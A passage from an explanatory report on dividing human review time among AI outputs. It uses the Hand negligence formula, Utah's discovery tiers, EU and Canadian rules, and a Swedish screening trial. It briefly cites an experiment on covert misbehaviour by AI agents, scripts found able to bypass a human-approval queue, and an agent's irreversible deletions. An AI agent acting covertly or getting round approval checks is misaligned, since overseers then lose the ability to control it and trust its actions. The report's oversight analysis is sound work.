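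New Hampshire relied mainly on disclosure. From October 2010, two counties required the parties to give more detailed facts when they filed their claims and to disclose evidence automatically. Cases did not finish any faster, and discovery disputes still arose in about one case in ten. The new rules had lawyers write their own timetable instead of attending a scheduling conference at court, and the lawyers chose the same time frames as before. The main change was that default judgments, which plaintiffs can win when the defendant doesn't respond, fell from 19 to 12 percent. According to *Benefits and Costs of Civil Justice Reform*, the state still extended the changes to all its courts in 2013.

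The evaluators in Utah thought that automatic disclosure had done much to increase settlements, because it gave both sides enough information to negotiate. New Hampshire's experience makes it less likely that this is the full explanation, and suggests that disclosure doesn't speed up cases unless someone sets a deadline. However, all three evaluations compared cases before and after a reform, and the states have different caseloads and lawyers, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about which rule matters most.

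England's business courts set the extent of discovery, which they call disclosure, by issue instead of by the size of the claim. For each disputed issue, the parties propose one of five models, and the court decides whether that model is suitable. The lightest covers only documents that a party already knows are harmful to its case, and the heaviest requires a wide search. A £10 million dispute can therefore have a wide search on one issue and almost none on another. Plaintiffs gain less by exaggerating the amount, but the lawyers have to discuss every issue, which brings back some of the work that Utah's tiers avoid.

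### Ten years later

The National Center for State Courts studied Utah again to see whether the gains had lasted. For *The Longer-term Impact of Civil Justice Reform*, Hannaford-Agor and Hamilton (2025) repeated some of the earlier analyses, talked with judges and lawyers, and surveyed lawyers about how they had responded to the rules. The State Justice Institute's *Utah 10-Year Retrospective on Utah Civil Discovery Reforms* (2024) presented the project's interim findings, which covered cases filed from 2013 to 2019.

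Discovery disputes had continued to fall. Cases in Tiers 1 and 3 still finished sooner than before the reform, but not as quickly as in the first two years after it. Tier 2 cases took longer than in 2011. Parties were less likely to file the certificate of readiness on time than just after the reform.

Lawyers told the researchers that judges managed cases and enforced the limits and deadlines inconsistently. The State Justice Institute says this may explain some of the lost speed. More than half of the lawyers surveyed wanted strict enforcement, though many lawyers had criticised the rules ten years earlier. Part of the problem may have been that judges weren't using the courts' own software. In 2014 many didn't know it could track compliance with the discovery deadlines.

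Tier 2 may have done worst because it contained the family cases, which made up 86 percent of its contested cases in the 2012 sample. If divorces slowed down, so would the whole tier. Uneven enforcement doesn't explain the difference, since judges were presumably no stricter with the other tiers. Some cases filed in 2018 and 2019 were probably also still open when the pandemic disrupted the courts. Utah's separate tier for family cases now has a limit of 90 days, half of what Tier 2 allows.

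The interim findings also show that lawyers had become more likely to put torts in Tier 3. This could be more tier inflation, but it could also be because Utah has kept the same dollar thresholds since 2011. As medical bills and wages rise, the same injury produces a larger claim, so cases move into higher tiers even if nobody exaggerates.

Judges still disagree about how strict to be. In *Prisbrey v Prisbrey* (2026), a Utah divorce case, the trial judge asked the wife's lawyer whether he had made the required disclosures. The lawyer said he was "not prepared to speak to that", although he had acknowledged that discovery was over. The judge later relied on evidence the wife produced late. According to the legal commentary site Divorce.law, the Court of Appeals ruled that the judge had been wrong to treat excluding late evidence as optional. The case was about disclosure, not the tier limits,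 but both depend on judges applying the penalties.

### Preset limits for AI reviewers

Utah's results concern lawyers, so applying them to AI oversight is an inference. Suppose a bank's AI system drafts letters to customers. The bank allows reviewers two minutes for a letter about a small fee and ten minutes for one about a loan, and a reviewer who needs longer has to log a request. These limits would be easy to apply from the first day.

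If reviewers logged a request for only 1 percent of letters, the bank couldn't tell whether two minutes was usually enough, because reviewers might be taking longer without asking or approving letters they hadn't finished reading. Utah's evaluators had the same problem with side agreements and had to rely on what lawyers remembered. The bank has better options: it can compare the log with the time its software records for each letter, and give some letters a second, unhurried review. Somebody also has to act on the results, or reviewers may gradually stop following the limits, as seems to have happened with Utah's deadlines.

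The bank could also avoid Utah's problem of not knowing which change had worked. It could introduce the time limits in a few randomly chosen teams, keep the others as they were, and make any other changes separately. After a few months it would know whether the limits had moved reviewers' time towards the letters where a mistake would do the most harm.

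## How should a fixed amount of review time be divided among AI outputs?

An organisation that sets review times in advance, as Utah's courts do with discovery limits, still has to decide how much time each output gets. Each minute should go to the output where it is expected to prevent the most loss. That depends on the stakes, how likely an error is, and how much more a reviewer would catch by reading for longer. US judges weigh similar quantities when they decide whether someone was careless, using a formula from a case about an unattended barge.

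### Nobody aboard the *Anna C*

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug adjusted the ropes that held it and five other barges. Soon afterwards the ropes gave way, the barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

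In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke away was partly to blame. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is liable if B is less than P × L. For example, if a $50 rope would prevent a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 loss, the expected loss is $100, so the owner should buy the rope.

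Hand put no figures on any of the three variables. He noted that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour, but that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The court decided only that, in a harbour this busy, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

The Second Circuit also counted only the harm that a bargee could have prevented. Hand saw no reason to think that the men from the tug would have listened to a bargee's objections about the ropes, so the owner could still recover for all of the propeller damage. But a bargee would have found the leak and called for help, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. The same distinction applies to human review of AI, because a reviewer can prevent harm only from the errors they catch.

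### From one precaution to a shared budget

Suppose an output in class i has a probability pᵢ of being wrong, and an uncorrected error costs Lᵢ. A reviewer who spends t minutes on it has a catch rate of dᵢ(t). The expected loss averted per output is then:

pᵢ × Lᵢ × dᵢ(t)

By Hand's reasoning, a review is worth doing if it costs less than this. When the review budget is fixed, though, a minute spent on one output is a minute taken from another. If the last minute on an invoice averts $1 and another minute on a contract would avert $3, moving that minute gains $2. The organisation should keep moving minutes until no move helps. At that point the last minute averts the same expected loss in every class that gets any review:

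pᵢ × Lᵢ × dᵢ′(tᵢ) = λ

Here dᵢ′(tᵢ) is the rate at which extra time raises the catch rate, and λ (lambda) is the value of the last minute. A class gets no review if even its first minute would avert less harm than λ. Like Powell's test for earlier hearings, this rule depends on how much a little more of a safeguard would add.

The rule assumes that each minute of review adds less than the one before, which isn't always true. A reviewer who needs ten minutes to find the right file catches nothing in the first nine. In such cases, the organisation should compare complete reviews instead of single minutes.

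### Three classes and 100 hours

In an invented example, a company's AI system answers customers' questions, prepares invoices and drafts contracts. Its reviewers have 6,000 minutes a week.

| Class | Outputs a week | Chance of error | Loss per error | Expected loss per output | Expected loss for the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10,000 | 2% | $20 | $0.40 | $4,000 |
| Invoices | 1,000 | 3% | $1,000 | $30 | $30,000 |
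| Contracts | 50 | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 | $50,000 |

Assume that d(t) = 0.8(1 − e^(−0.2t)) for all three. Reviewers then catch about 15 percent of errors after one minute, 51 percent after five and 69 percent after ten, and they never catch more than 80 percent. A real company would have to measure its own reviewers' catch rate.

With this curve, the value of a little more time on an output is 0.16 × p × L × e^(−0.2t) dollars a minute. Setting this equal for invoices and contracts gives:

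30 × e^(−0.2 × invoice minutes) = 1,000 × e^(−0.2 × contract minutes)

So each contract should get about 17.5 minutes more than each invoice (5 × ln(1,000 ÷ 30)). Dividing 6,000 minutes among 1,000 invoices and 50 contracts this way gives each invoice 4.9 minutes and each contract 22.4. The last minute spent on either prevents about $1.81 in losses. The first minute spent on a reply would prevent only about 6 cents, so replies get no review time.

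| How the company divides the time | Minutes per reply | Minutes per invoice | Minutes per contract | Expected loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $6,900 |
| In proportion to L | 0.02 | 1.0 | 96.8 | $44,200 |
| In proportion to p × L | 0.03 | 2.1 | 71.4 | $48,400 |
| By equal value of the last minute | 0 | 4.9 | 22.4 | $54,500 |

Giving every output equal time is a poor choice here, because replies take up nine-tenths of the budget. Dividing the time by stakes is much better but still wastes a lot of it. After 22.4 minutes on each contract, reviewers have caught nearly 80 percent of the errors. Extending each review to 96.8 minutes would take another 3,700 minutes in total and avert only about $450 more in losses. The company could avert over $10,000 by spending that time on invoices.

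Invoices should also get more review time than their stakes alone would justify, because they are three times as likely as contracts to be wrong. But dividing time in proportion to the chance of error times the stakes (p × L) still falls about $6,100 short of the best result, because it ignores how quickly the returns on extra review time diminish.

Hand's formula can also help set the review budget. If a reviewer's minute costs $1, the company should pay for more than 6,000 minutes, because the 6,000th averts $1.81 of harm. The harm averted by each additional minute falls to $1 at about 9,100 minutes.

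### What a reviewer can do about an error

If reviewers couldn't recognise a bad contract clause however long they looked, contracts should get none of their time. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives a medical example, in which a hospital uses AI to detect tumours from patterns that doctors can't see and asks the doctors to verify the results. Htin applies Hand's formula to human oversight and says the burden of checking then approaches infinity. But the hospital can pay for the doctors' time. Checking fails because the catch rate stays near zero, as it did for the clerk who checked doses without seeing the patient's record.

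The benchmark in *Risk Is Not Review Value* contained 720 AI answers, half of them wrong, and reviewers could check 144. Ranking the answers by risk alone selected about 43 errors that someone could correct from the available evidence. Ranking them by risk, fixability, impact and cost selected about 102 such errors.

However, the second ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed. In one run it selected 93 percent of the wrong numbers, the errors the researchers had classed as least serious. Because answers that overstated the scope of a claim were hard to correct, it selected none of them, even though the researchers had rated these errors twice as serious. The main measure of success did not count blocking an answer that nobody could fix. In practice a reviewer can often block such an answer, so a company estimating the catch rate should count any action that prevents the loss.

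### When nobody knows the error rate

Htin calls the probability of harm from AI "largely unforeseeable", which would leave Hand's formula without one of its terms. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), part of the difficulty is that a developer can't predict which false statement a model will make in response to a new request. Others think the law should require more foresight. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that fabrication may be a calculable result of a model's design and the material it receives, which would make it a foreseeable engineering risk. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, says that developers choose to build opaque systems, so they shouldn't escape liability for injuries by citing that opacity.

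To divide its review time, the company needs to know roughly what share of its contracts contain errors, but it doesn't need to know which ones. An insurer similarly estimates how many houses will burn down without knowing which. Htin suggests collecting such figures in a central database of AI failures and through insurers, who see claims from many firms.

A rough estimate of the error rate, p, may be good enough. Suppose the true rate for contracts is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. The best review time per contract would fall from 22.4 to 11.4 minutes, but a company that kept to 22.4 minutes would still avert 97 percent of the loss it could have averted. If the true rate were 10 percent, it would avert over 99 percent. Large errors in p do little harm here because the best review time changes only with the logarithm of p.

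Putting an output in the wrong class is more dangerous. Even if over half of the replies were wrong, they would not justify routine review as long as each error cost $20. But suppose one reply in a hundred gives medical advice, and an error in it would cost $200,000. The expected loss from the average reply would then be about $40, more than that from an invoice, and the company would review none of the replies. It could discover this by randomly checking the classes that get no routine review.

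A company can also learn about error rates while it spends its budget. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies surveys in which an AI system predicts people's answers and human answers correct the predictions. The method requests the next human answer for the question where it could plausibly improve the estimate most for its cost. It is more likely to choose a question with few human answers because the error on that question is more uncertain.

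If the difficulty of each question were known in advance, the best number of human answers for it would be proportional to the square root of the variation that the AI predictions can't explain. A question with four times as much of this variation should get only twice as many answers, because extra answers have diminishing returns. In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7 percent fewer human answers. In a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5 percent.

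The real saving was small, and Ye and colleagues were using the square-root rule to estimate averages, which is a different problem from finding individual errors such as bad contracts. Their work is more useful as evidence that an organisation can start dividing review time without knowing its error rates and adjust as it learns.

Past data can still miss a situation that nobody has thought of. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes an October 2023 accident involving a Cruise self-driving car. The car had detected and tracked a pedestrian, but after a collision its software failed to recognise that the person was trapped underneath. The car then pulled over, its standard manoeuvre, and dragged the pedestrian along. An error rate for ordinary pulling over would have been little help in assessing this case.

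### Losses that nobody can undo

If an AI agent deletes the only copy of a database, reviewing the deletion afterwards can't prevent the loss, so any check has to come first. A clean record is weak evidence that the check is unnecessary. An agent that makes an unrecoverable mistake once in every 1,000 deletions has about a 61 percent chance of completing 500 without one. If the mistake would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $10,000 per deletion, even if the agent has made no mistakes so far.

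Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that some severe failures are so rare that an organisation may never see enough cases to justify removing human approval. Success at one task also doesn't show that an agent is safe at another. For example, hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that it can safely replace the credentials that systems use to log in. Jarmak therefore recommends permanent human approval for irreversible actions and those that could do very widespread damage, when the potential harm is greater than the agent's record can justify risking. This is an engineering judgement, and Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for such policies is limited.

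When losses are extreme, the formula's result can depend almost entirely on a guessed probability. If an error could cost $10 billion, a probability of one in a million gives an expected loss of $10,000 per output, and one in ten million gives $1,000. Few organisations could use their own records to tell those probabilities apart. The company in the example could tolerate a tenfold error about contracts because it had a reasonable idea of the loss and its budget was fixed. But a tenfold error may reverse its decision about whether to allow an action at all.

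### Losses that other people bear

So far L has meant the whole loss, whoever suffers it. A company that counts only its own losses will divide its time differently. Suppose a contract error costs customers $99,000 and the company $1,000. To minimize its own losses, the company should spend about half a minute on each contract, compared with 22.4 minutes when it counts everyone's losses. The total loss averted would then fall from $54,500 to about $20,400.

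Lawsuits can make companies bear more of these losses, but not reliably. A company can't pay more than it owns, and Selbst (2020) predicted in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that people injured by AI-assisted decisions would regularly lose out under current negligence law.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this limit with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among safety programmes costing $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. The table shows what each step up in spending would be worth, based on those figures.

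| Step | Extra cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss averted for everyone | Expected loss averted for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme to basic | $10 million | 2% → 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | 1% → 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | 0.5% → 0.1% | $800 million | $20 million |

Every step is worth its cost to society, but a developer that must pay for any catastrophe, however careful it was, gains only from the first step. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence law, under which a developer that takes reasonable care may avoid liability altogether and so has a reason to pay for the more expensive programmes. This works only if courts can recognise reasonable care and the developer expects them to. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments also need to regulate developers before any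 harm occurs.

For everyday review, the simplest remedy is to estimate L from the customer's position. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim might need to make only a small correction, while the customer might lose several months' rent.

### The case for a minimum that costs can't remove

Someone who adds up costs and benefits honestly can still treat individuals badly. In the 1970s Ford decided not to add an $11 safety feature to its Pinto cars that could have prevented deadly explosions. It argued that the feature would cost $137 million across all its cars and avert only $49.5 million in losses. Ford had apparently applied Hand's formula to the totals, but a jury found it negligent and awarded $125 million in punitive damages.

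In *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, the legal scholar Emad Atiq argues that courts should compare the person who would bear the greatest burden from a precaution with the person who would face the greatest expected loss without it, before they compare totals. Jotwell's review of the article, *Does the Hand Formula Express Efficiency or Justice or Both*, gives the example of a corporation that could spend $1,001 to remove a 10 percent chance of a $10,000 loss to one resident. The usual formula doesn't require the precaution, because it costs a dollar more than the expected loss of $1,000. Atiq's version would require it, because each of the corporation's 100 shareholders would pay about $10, while the resident faces the entire expected loss.

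The Pinto case fits this theory less neatly than it seems. Spread over the same cars, the $49.5 million is about $4 a car, still less than $11. Atiq has to add that some victims' lives were worth much more than the $200,000 in the calculation, and that buyers would probably have shared the $11 with shareholders. Still, the principle is attractive for AI review. Saving 10,000 customers a few seconds of waiting each shouldn't justify letting one of them lose a home because nobody checked a decision.

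Minimum safeguards also protect against mistaken or self-serving estimates. A manager who is short of reviewers can find a reason to lower p or L, but a rule that a person must approve every deletion of customer records applies whatever the estimates are. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of this kind. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override its output and stop the system. The EU has postponed this requirement for many high-risk systems until December 2027.

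### The case against, and what a minimum costs

Every fixed safeguard uses time that could have prevented harm elsewhere. If the company in the example had to look at each customer reply for 15 seconds, the checks would take 2,500 minutes. The expected loss averted would fall from $54,500 to about $48,900, because the reviewers would have less time for invoices and contracts. People with faulty invoices would be less protected, even though the safeguard would do almost nothing for people with faulty replies.

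Jarmak similarly argues against reviewing every agent action in the same depth, because this leaves less scrutiny for each case. Jarmak cites an experiment on covert misbehaviour by AI agents in which having people review only selected cases improved detection by about 15 percent over having them review everything, at the same rate of false alarms. The experiment didn't involve ordinary business outputs, so the gain may not be the same size for them.

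The Jotwell review objects that comparing people one at a time could let one extraordinarily vulnerable person force everyone to pay for a very burdensome precaution. Many small precautions can also add up, until a product becomes too expensive for some of the people they were meant to protect. Atiq replies that the comparison can give less weight to an individual when the total cost is very large. That is sensible, but it makes the safeguard depend partly on cost, which it was supposed to exclude.

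These objections are strongest against minimums that apply to everything. If the company instead guaranteed every contract at least 30 minutes of review, the loss averted would fall by only about $360, or less than 1 percent. A narrow minimum for a few severe or irreversible outputs therefore protects against errors in estimating p or L at little cost. It would cost much more if those outputs were common, and the company would then have to hire more reviewers or let the AI system do less.

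Some safeguards take hardly any of the reviewers' routine time, such as a way for customers to challenge a decision or a button that lets an operator stop the system. *When Should Humans Step In?* recommends showing the final decision-maker which parts of an AI assessment no human has evaluated, and letting them order a full review.

A minimum level of review also has to work as described. Jarmak built a queue in which agents' actions were supposed to wait for human approval, but an audit later found scripts that could bypass it. The company should test its own safeguard by having a reviewer reject a contract and checking that the system can't send it.

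## How should AI outputs be sorted into tiers of review?

Dividing review time by class works only if the outputs in each class carry similar risk. The European Union and Canada already tie human oversight to risk, but they mostly rate whole systems. The best evidence for sorting individual cases comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where an AI score determined whether one radiologist or two read each woman's X-rays.

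### Article 14 and its new dates

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight of a high-risk system to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider that builds the system can include safeguards in it or identify measures for the deployer that uses it to carry out. Either way, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and stay aware that people tend to rely too much on its output.

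Only remote identification of people by their face or another physical feature requires a minimum number of reviewers. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. For example, a stadium whose cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans would need two people to check the match before turning the visitor away. But national or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A mistaken match in those fields could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so proportionality can remove a safeguard where an error would be especially serious.

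Article 14 is law, but most of the systems it was written for don't have to comply yet. The first substantive amendment to the Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the deadlines, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. One reason for the delay was that companies still lacked the technical standards that would turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

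### Canada's four levels

Canadian federal departments must fill in a questionnaire before using an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The questionnaire gives the system an impact level from I to IV. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023 version) sets out what each level requires, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains how outside experts examine a system before launch.

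| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum score | Up to 25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Typical effects of a decision | Reversible and brief | Probably reversible and short-term | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and permanent |
| Who can make the final decision | The system | The system | A person | A person |
| Experts who must review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |

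The Canadian government has since revised the directive, but guidance from May 2026 still ties peer review and human involvement to the level. Draft changes in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would also involve people in quality assurance at the two lower levels and let them override the system.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers even a system that only recommends approving or refusing a benefit, so departments can't avoid it just by having an official sign off on each decision. The directive doesn't cover a program that applies a plain legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

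In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, including 52 for effects on people and the environment and 55 for the data the system uses. A system that scored all 52 points for its effects and none elsewhere would reach 31 percent, which is Level II, and could decide cases without a person. A real system with such severe effects would probably score points elsewhere too, for instance by using personal data.

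Safeguards can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for measures such as consultation, audit trails and appeal routes has its risk score cut by 15 percent. This would take a project with 95 points down to about 81, moving it from Level III to Level II, where no person has to make the decision. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but even a good appeal route doesn't help people who never use it.

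### One label for thousands of outputs

A single system can produce outputs with very different stakes. A benefits office might use one AI system to remind people of appointments, correct addresses, approve straightforward claims and recommend stopping payments. If the stopped payments put the system at Canada's Level III, a person must also make the final decision to approve every straightforward claim. At Level II, no person has to make the final decision on the claims or the stopped payments.

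In *AI Risk Assessment*, Claudio Novelli and colleagues (2024) also argue that the AI Act sorts systems by broad areas of application and lacks a clear method for assessing risk in concrete situations. They propose building realistic scenarios, using a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the case of a flood, for example, the damage depends on the hazard itself, how many people live in its path, how vulnerable they are and how well the authorities respond. Novelli and colleagues would assess AI risks by the same four factors and then use a proportionality test to weigh the competing values.

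At the benefits office, the hazard might be a wrongful refusal. Exposure is the number of claimants the system could refuse, and vulnerability depends on whether they have savings. The response includes how quickly the office corrects mistakes. The method would separate a refusal that causes a few weeks of inconvenience from one that leads someone to lose their home. However, it needs estimates that an office may not have. It was also designed to assess uses of AI systems, so applying it to each output would take another step.

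More recent proposals also try to match controls to the situation. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), advises in a checklist on automated decisions that high-risk uses need more formal, fail-safe oversight and that lower-risk uses may justify a lighter approach. This is sensible, but it leaves the organisation to decide what "lighter" means. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how to test whether the chosen oversight works, with options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. It would take an experiment to show that an office's reviewers catch more of the serious errors, because a checklist could confirm only that the office has features such as three tiers and a stop button.

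Rating whole systems still has advantages, because a department can do it once, before it buys the software, and the public can see the result. Sorting outputs requires a person or program to label each one, and any label may be wrong. The two methods can work together. Article 14's reference to context of use leaves room for a deployer to review some outputs more closely than others, and Canada's directive already singles out refusals of benefits in its rules on which decisions need a detailed explanation.

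### A randomised trial of one reader or two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays, although very few of the women have cancer. A Swedish trial tested whether an AI system could pick out the examinations that needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

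*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how software scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas after they had looked at the images without help. They were told to call back women in the riskiest 1 percent for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

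*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
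|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings, yet its radiologists found 76 more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. Before the trial, the researchers decided to tolerate an increase of up to 20 percent. They therefore have good evidence that the lighter procedure didn't miss many more cancers, but they haven't shown that it missed fewer. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the 12 percent as a reduction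 without mentioning this uncertainty.

If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. The next screening round would probably have found some of the others, and some may never have caused harm. Finding a cancer early can save a life, but part of the higher detection rate may come from unnecessary diagnoses.

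### Why the sorting worked

Before the researchers relied on the score, they had results from earlier studies of the same software version. In those studies, the highest-scoring tenth of examinations contained 87 to 90 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 45 percent of the interval cancers. A low score therefore didn't prove that a woman was healthy, and a radiologist still looked at her images.

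Lång and colleagues could also find out who had cancer. They used tissue samples to check the women who were called back, and the two-year follow-up revealed many of the cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed. Without that follow-up, a system that overlooked more cancers would have appeared to save time without losing accuracy.

The readers were also experienced. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had worked in breast imaging for more than two years, and only those 15 were allowed to read examinations alone. Twelve of them read at least 5,000 examinations a year. The results may not apply to less experienced readers, another AI system or another country.

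The trial can't separate the effect of the tiers from the effect of the software's help. Using one reader for most examinations saved time, but the extra cancers may have been detected because of the software's marks and displayed scores. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each examination, without sorting. Detection was 13.8 percent higher when the radiologist had AI support, so it is plausible that much of the Swedish gain came from the support. A third group, with the same marks but a second reader for a randomly chosen tenth of the women, would have shown what the sorting added.

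### A tier design for a benefits office

Applying this evidence to the review of AI outputs is an inference, because the radiologists were examining X-rays, which the AI had only sorted. Nobody has tested the design below.

Suppose a city benefits office uses an AI system to draft 10,000 letters and decisions a week. The severity of a possible error sets the starting tier. An output starts in Tier 1 if an error would cause only inconvenience, in Tier 2 if it would cost someone less than a week's income, and in Tier 3 if it would cost more than that or threaten their housing or care. The output then moves up one tier for each of these reasons, as far as Tier 4:

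- A later correction would leave much of the loss unrepaired. This doesn't apply to mere inconvenience.
- The same output affects more than 100 people.
- The error rate for this kind of output is above 5 percent, or the office hasn't measured it.

No answer moves an output down. The next table assumes that the office has measured the error rates and found them low.

| Output | Starting tier | Reason to move up | Final tier |
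|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of a routine appointment | 1 | None | 1 |
| One-off deduction of £15 | 2 | None | 2 |
| Refusal of a benefit to someone with savings | 3 | None, because back pay would repair most of the loss | 3 |
| The same refusal to someone facing eviction | 3 | Back pay would come too late | 4 |
| New standard letter on appeal deadlines, sent to 8,000 people | 3 | It affects more than 100 people | 4 |

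The two refusals could have identical wording and still differ much as disability and welfare payments did in George Eldridge's case. The standard letter would be easy to overlook because it doesn't decide anyone's claim, but one wrong date in it could make thousands of people miss their chance to appeal.

| Tier | Review |
|---|---|
| 1 | No routine review. Staff check a random sample after the office has sent the letters. |
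| 2 | Software compares the output with the claimant's file. A caseworker reads any that don't match, plus a random sample of the rest, before they go out. |
| 3 | A trained caseworker reads the file and makes the decision before anything goes out. |
| 4 | Two trained caseworkers read the file and decide separately. A supervisor settles any disagreement. |

The office could set the review time for each tier by comparing what the last minute of review achieves in each. It could also let staff or claimants move an output to a higher tier later if they notice something the rules missed.

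A points system would be more flexible, but it could let a harmless answer offset a severe one, as Canada's can. The stricter rule creates more work. If 600 outputs a week land in Tiers 3 and 4 and the caseworkers can handle 400, the office has to hire more caseworkers or stop using the system for some decisions, rather than relabel 200 outputs to reduce the workload.

The evidence for the upper tiers is stronger than for the lower ones. Tier 3 resembles Canada's rule that a person must make high-impact decisions, and Tier 4 resembles the EU's two-person check and the Swedish double reading. But the second reader in the Swedish trial could see the first reader's opinion, so the trial doesn't show whether separate decisions are better. It also doesn't support leaving outputs unread, as Tier 1 does, because at least one radiologist read every examination. Tier 1 is defensible mainly because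 its errors are supposed to do little harm.

The office would also start with less knowledge than the Swedish hospital had. A missed cancer is usually found eventually, but a claimant whom the office wrongly refuses may give up, and then nobody learns of the mistake. The Swedish score only had to predict the chance of cancer, while the office also has to judge how much an error would matter to each claimant.

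At launch the office wouldn't know its error rates, so every output would start one tier higher than in the examples, except those already in Tier 4. As the office measured its error rates, it could move outputs that proved reliable to lower tiers. It could also copy the Swedish trial by randomly assigning half of its cases to the tiers and half to its old procedure. Experienced caseworkers would then recheck a random sample from each half, without knowing which half each case came from, and count the errors that had got through.

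### Who gains from a wrong label

A deployer of AI usually gains by understating the stakes, because a low tier saves it money on review, whereas plaintiffs in Utah could gain by overstating them. A manager at the benefits office could call a three-month suspension a "payment adjustment", or split a £600 deduction into six deductions of £100 that each start in Tier 2.

Canada's questionnaire leaves room for this because each department scores its own system. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that never checked whether its system works worse for disabled people could end up with a lower level than one that checked and found a problem. This rewards departments for not checking, though it isn't evidence that they cheat. The benefits office should instead treat a missing answer as a reason for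 more review.

Some people benefit when a case is placed in too high a tier. A claimant who wants a human decision might exaggerate how soon an eviction is due. A caseworker who fears blame might put every refusal in Tier 4, and a head of department might do the same to justify a larger staff. Together, these choices take reviewers away from the people at most risk, even though each looks cautious on its own. The office can ask for an eviction notice, but it should put the case in the higher tier while it waits, because a wrongful refusal is harder to repair than an unnecessary review.

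Labels that are too low are harder to notice than labels that are too high. A caseworker who keeps getting trivial letters in Tier 3 will probably complain. If the office wrongly puts a suspension in Tier 1, no caseworker sees it before it goes out, and perhaps none ever does.

### Independent labels and random audits

The people who write the tier rules shouldn't pay for the reviewers or answer for how fast the office works. They also shouldn't rely on the AI system to label its own outputs. If the system overlooks an eviction notice in a claimant's file, it might wrongly refuse the claim and also label the refusal as less urgent. The office can avoid some of these double errors by basing the label on recorded facts, such as the type of decision, the amount and whether the claimant has savings.

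Canada uses outside experts to add some independence. Under its peer review guide, they must first check the department's answers and confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause their review until the department has dealt with it. Departments must also publish the assessment results, so anyone can question a score that looks too low.

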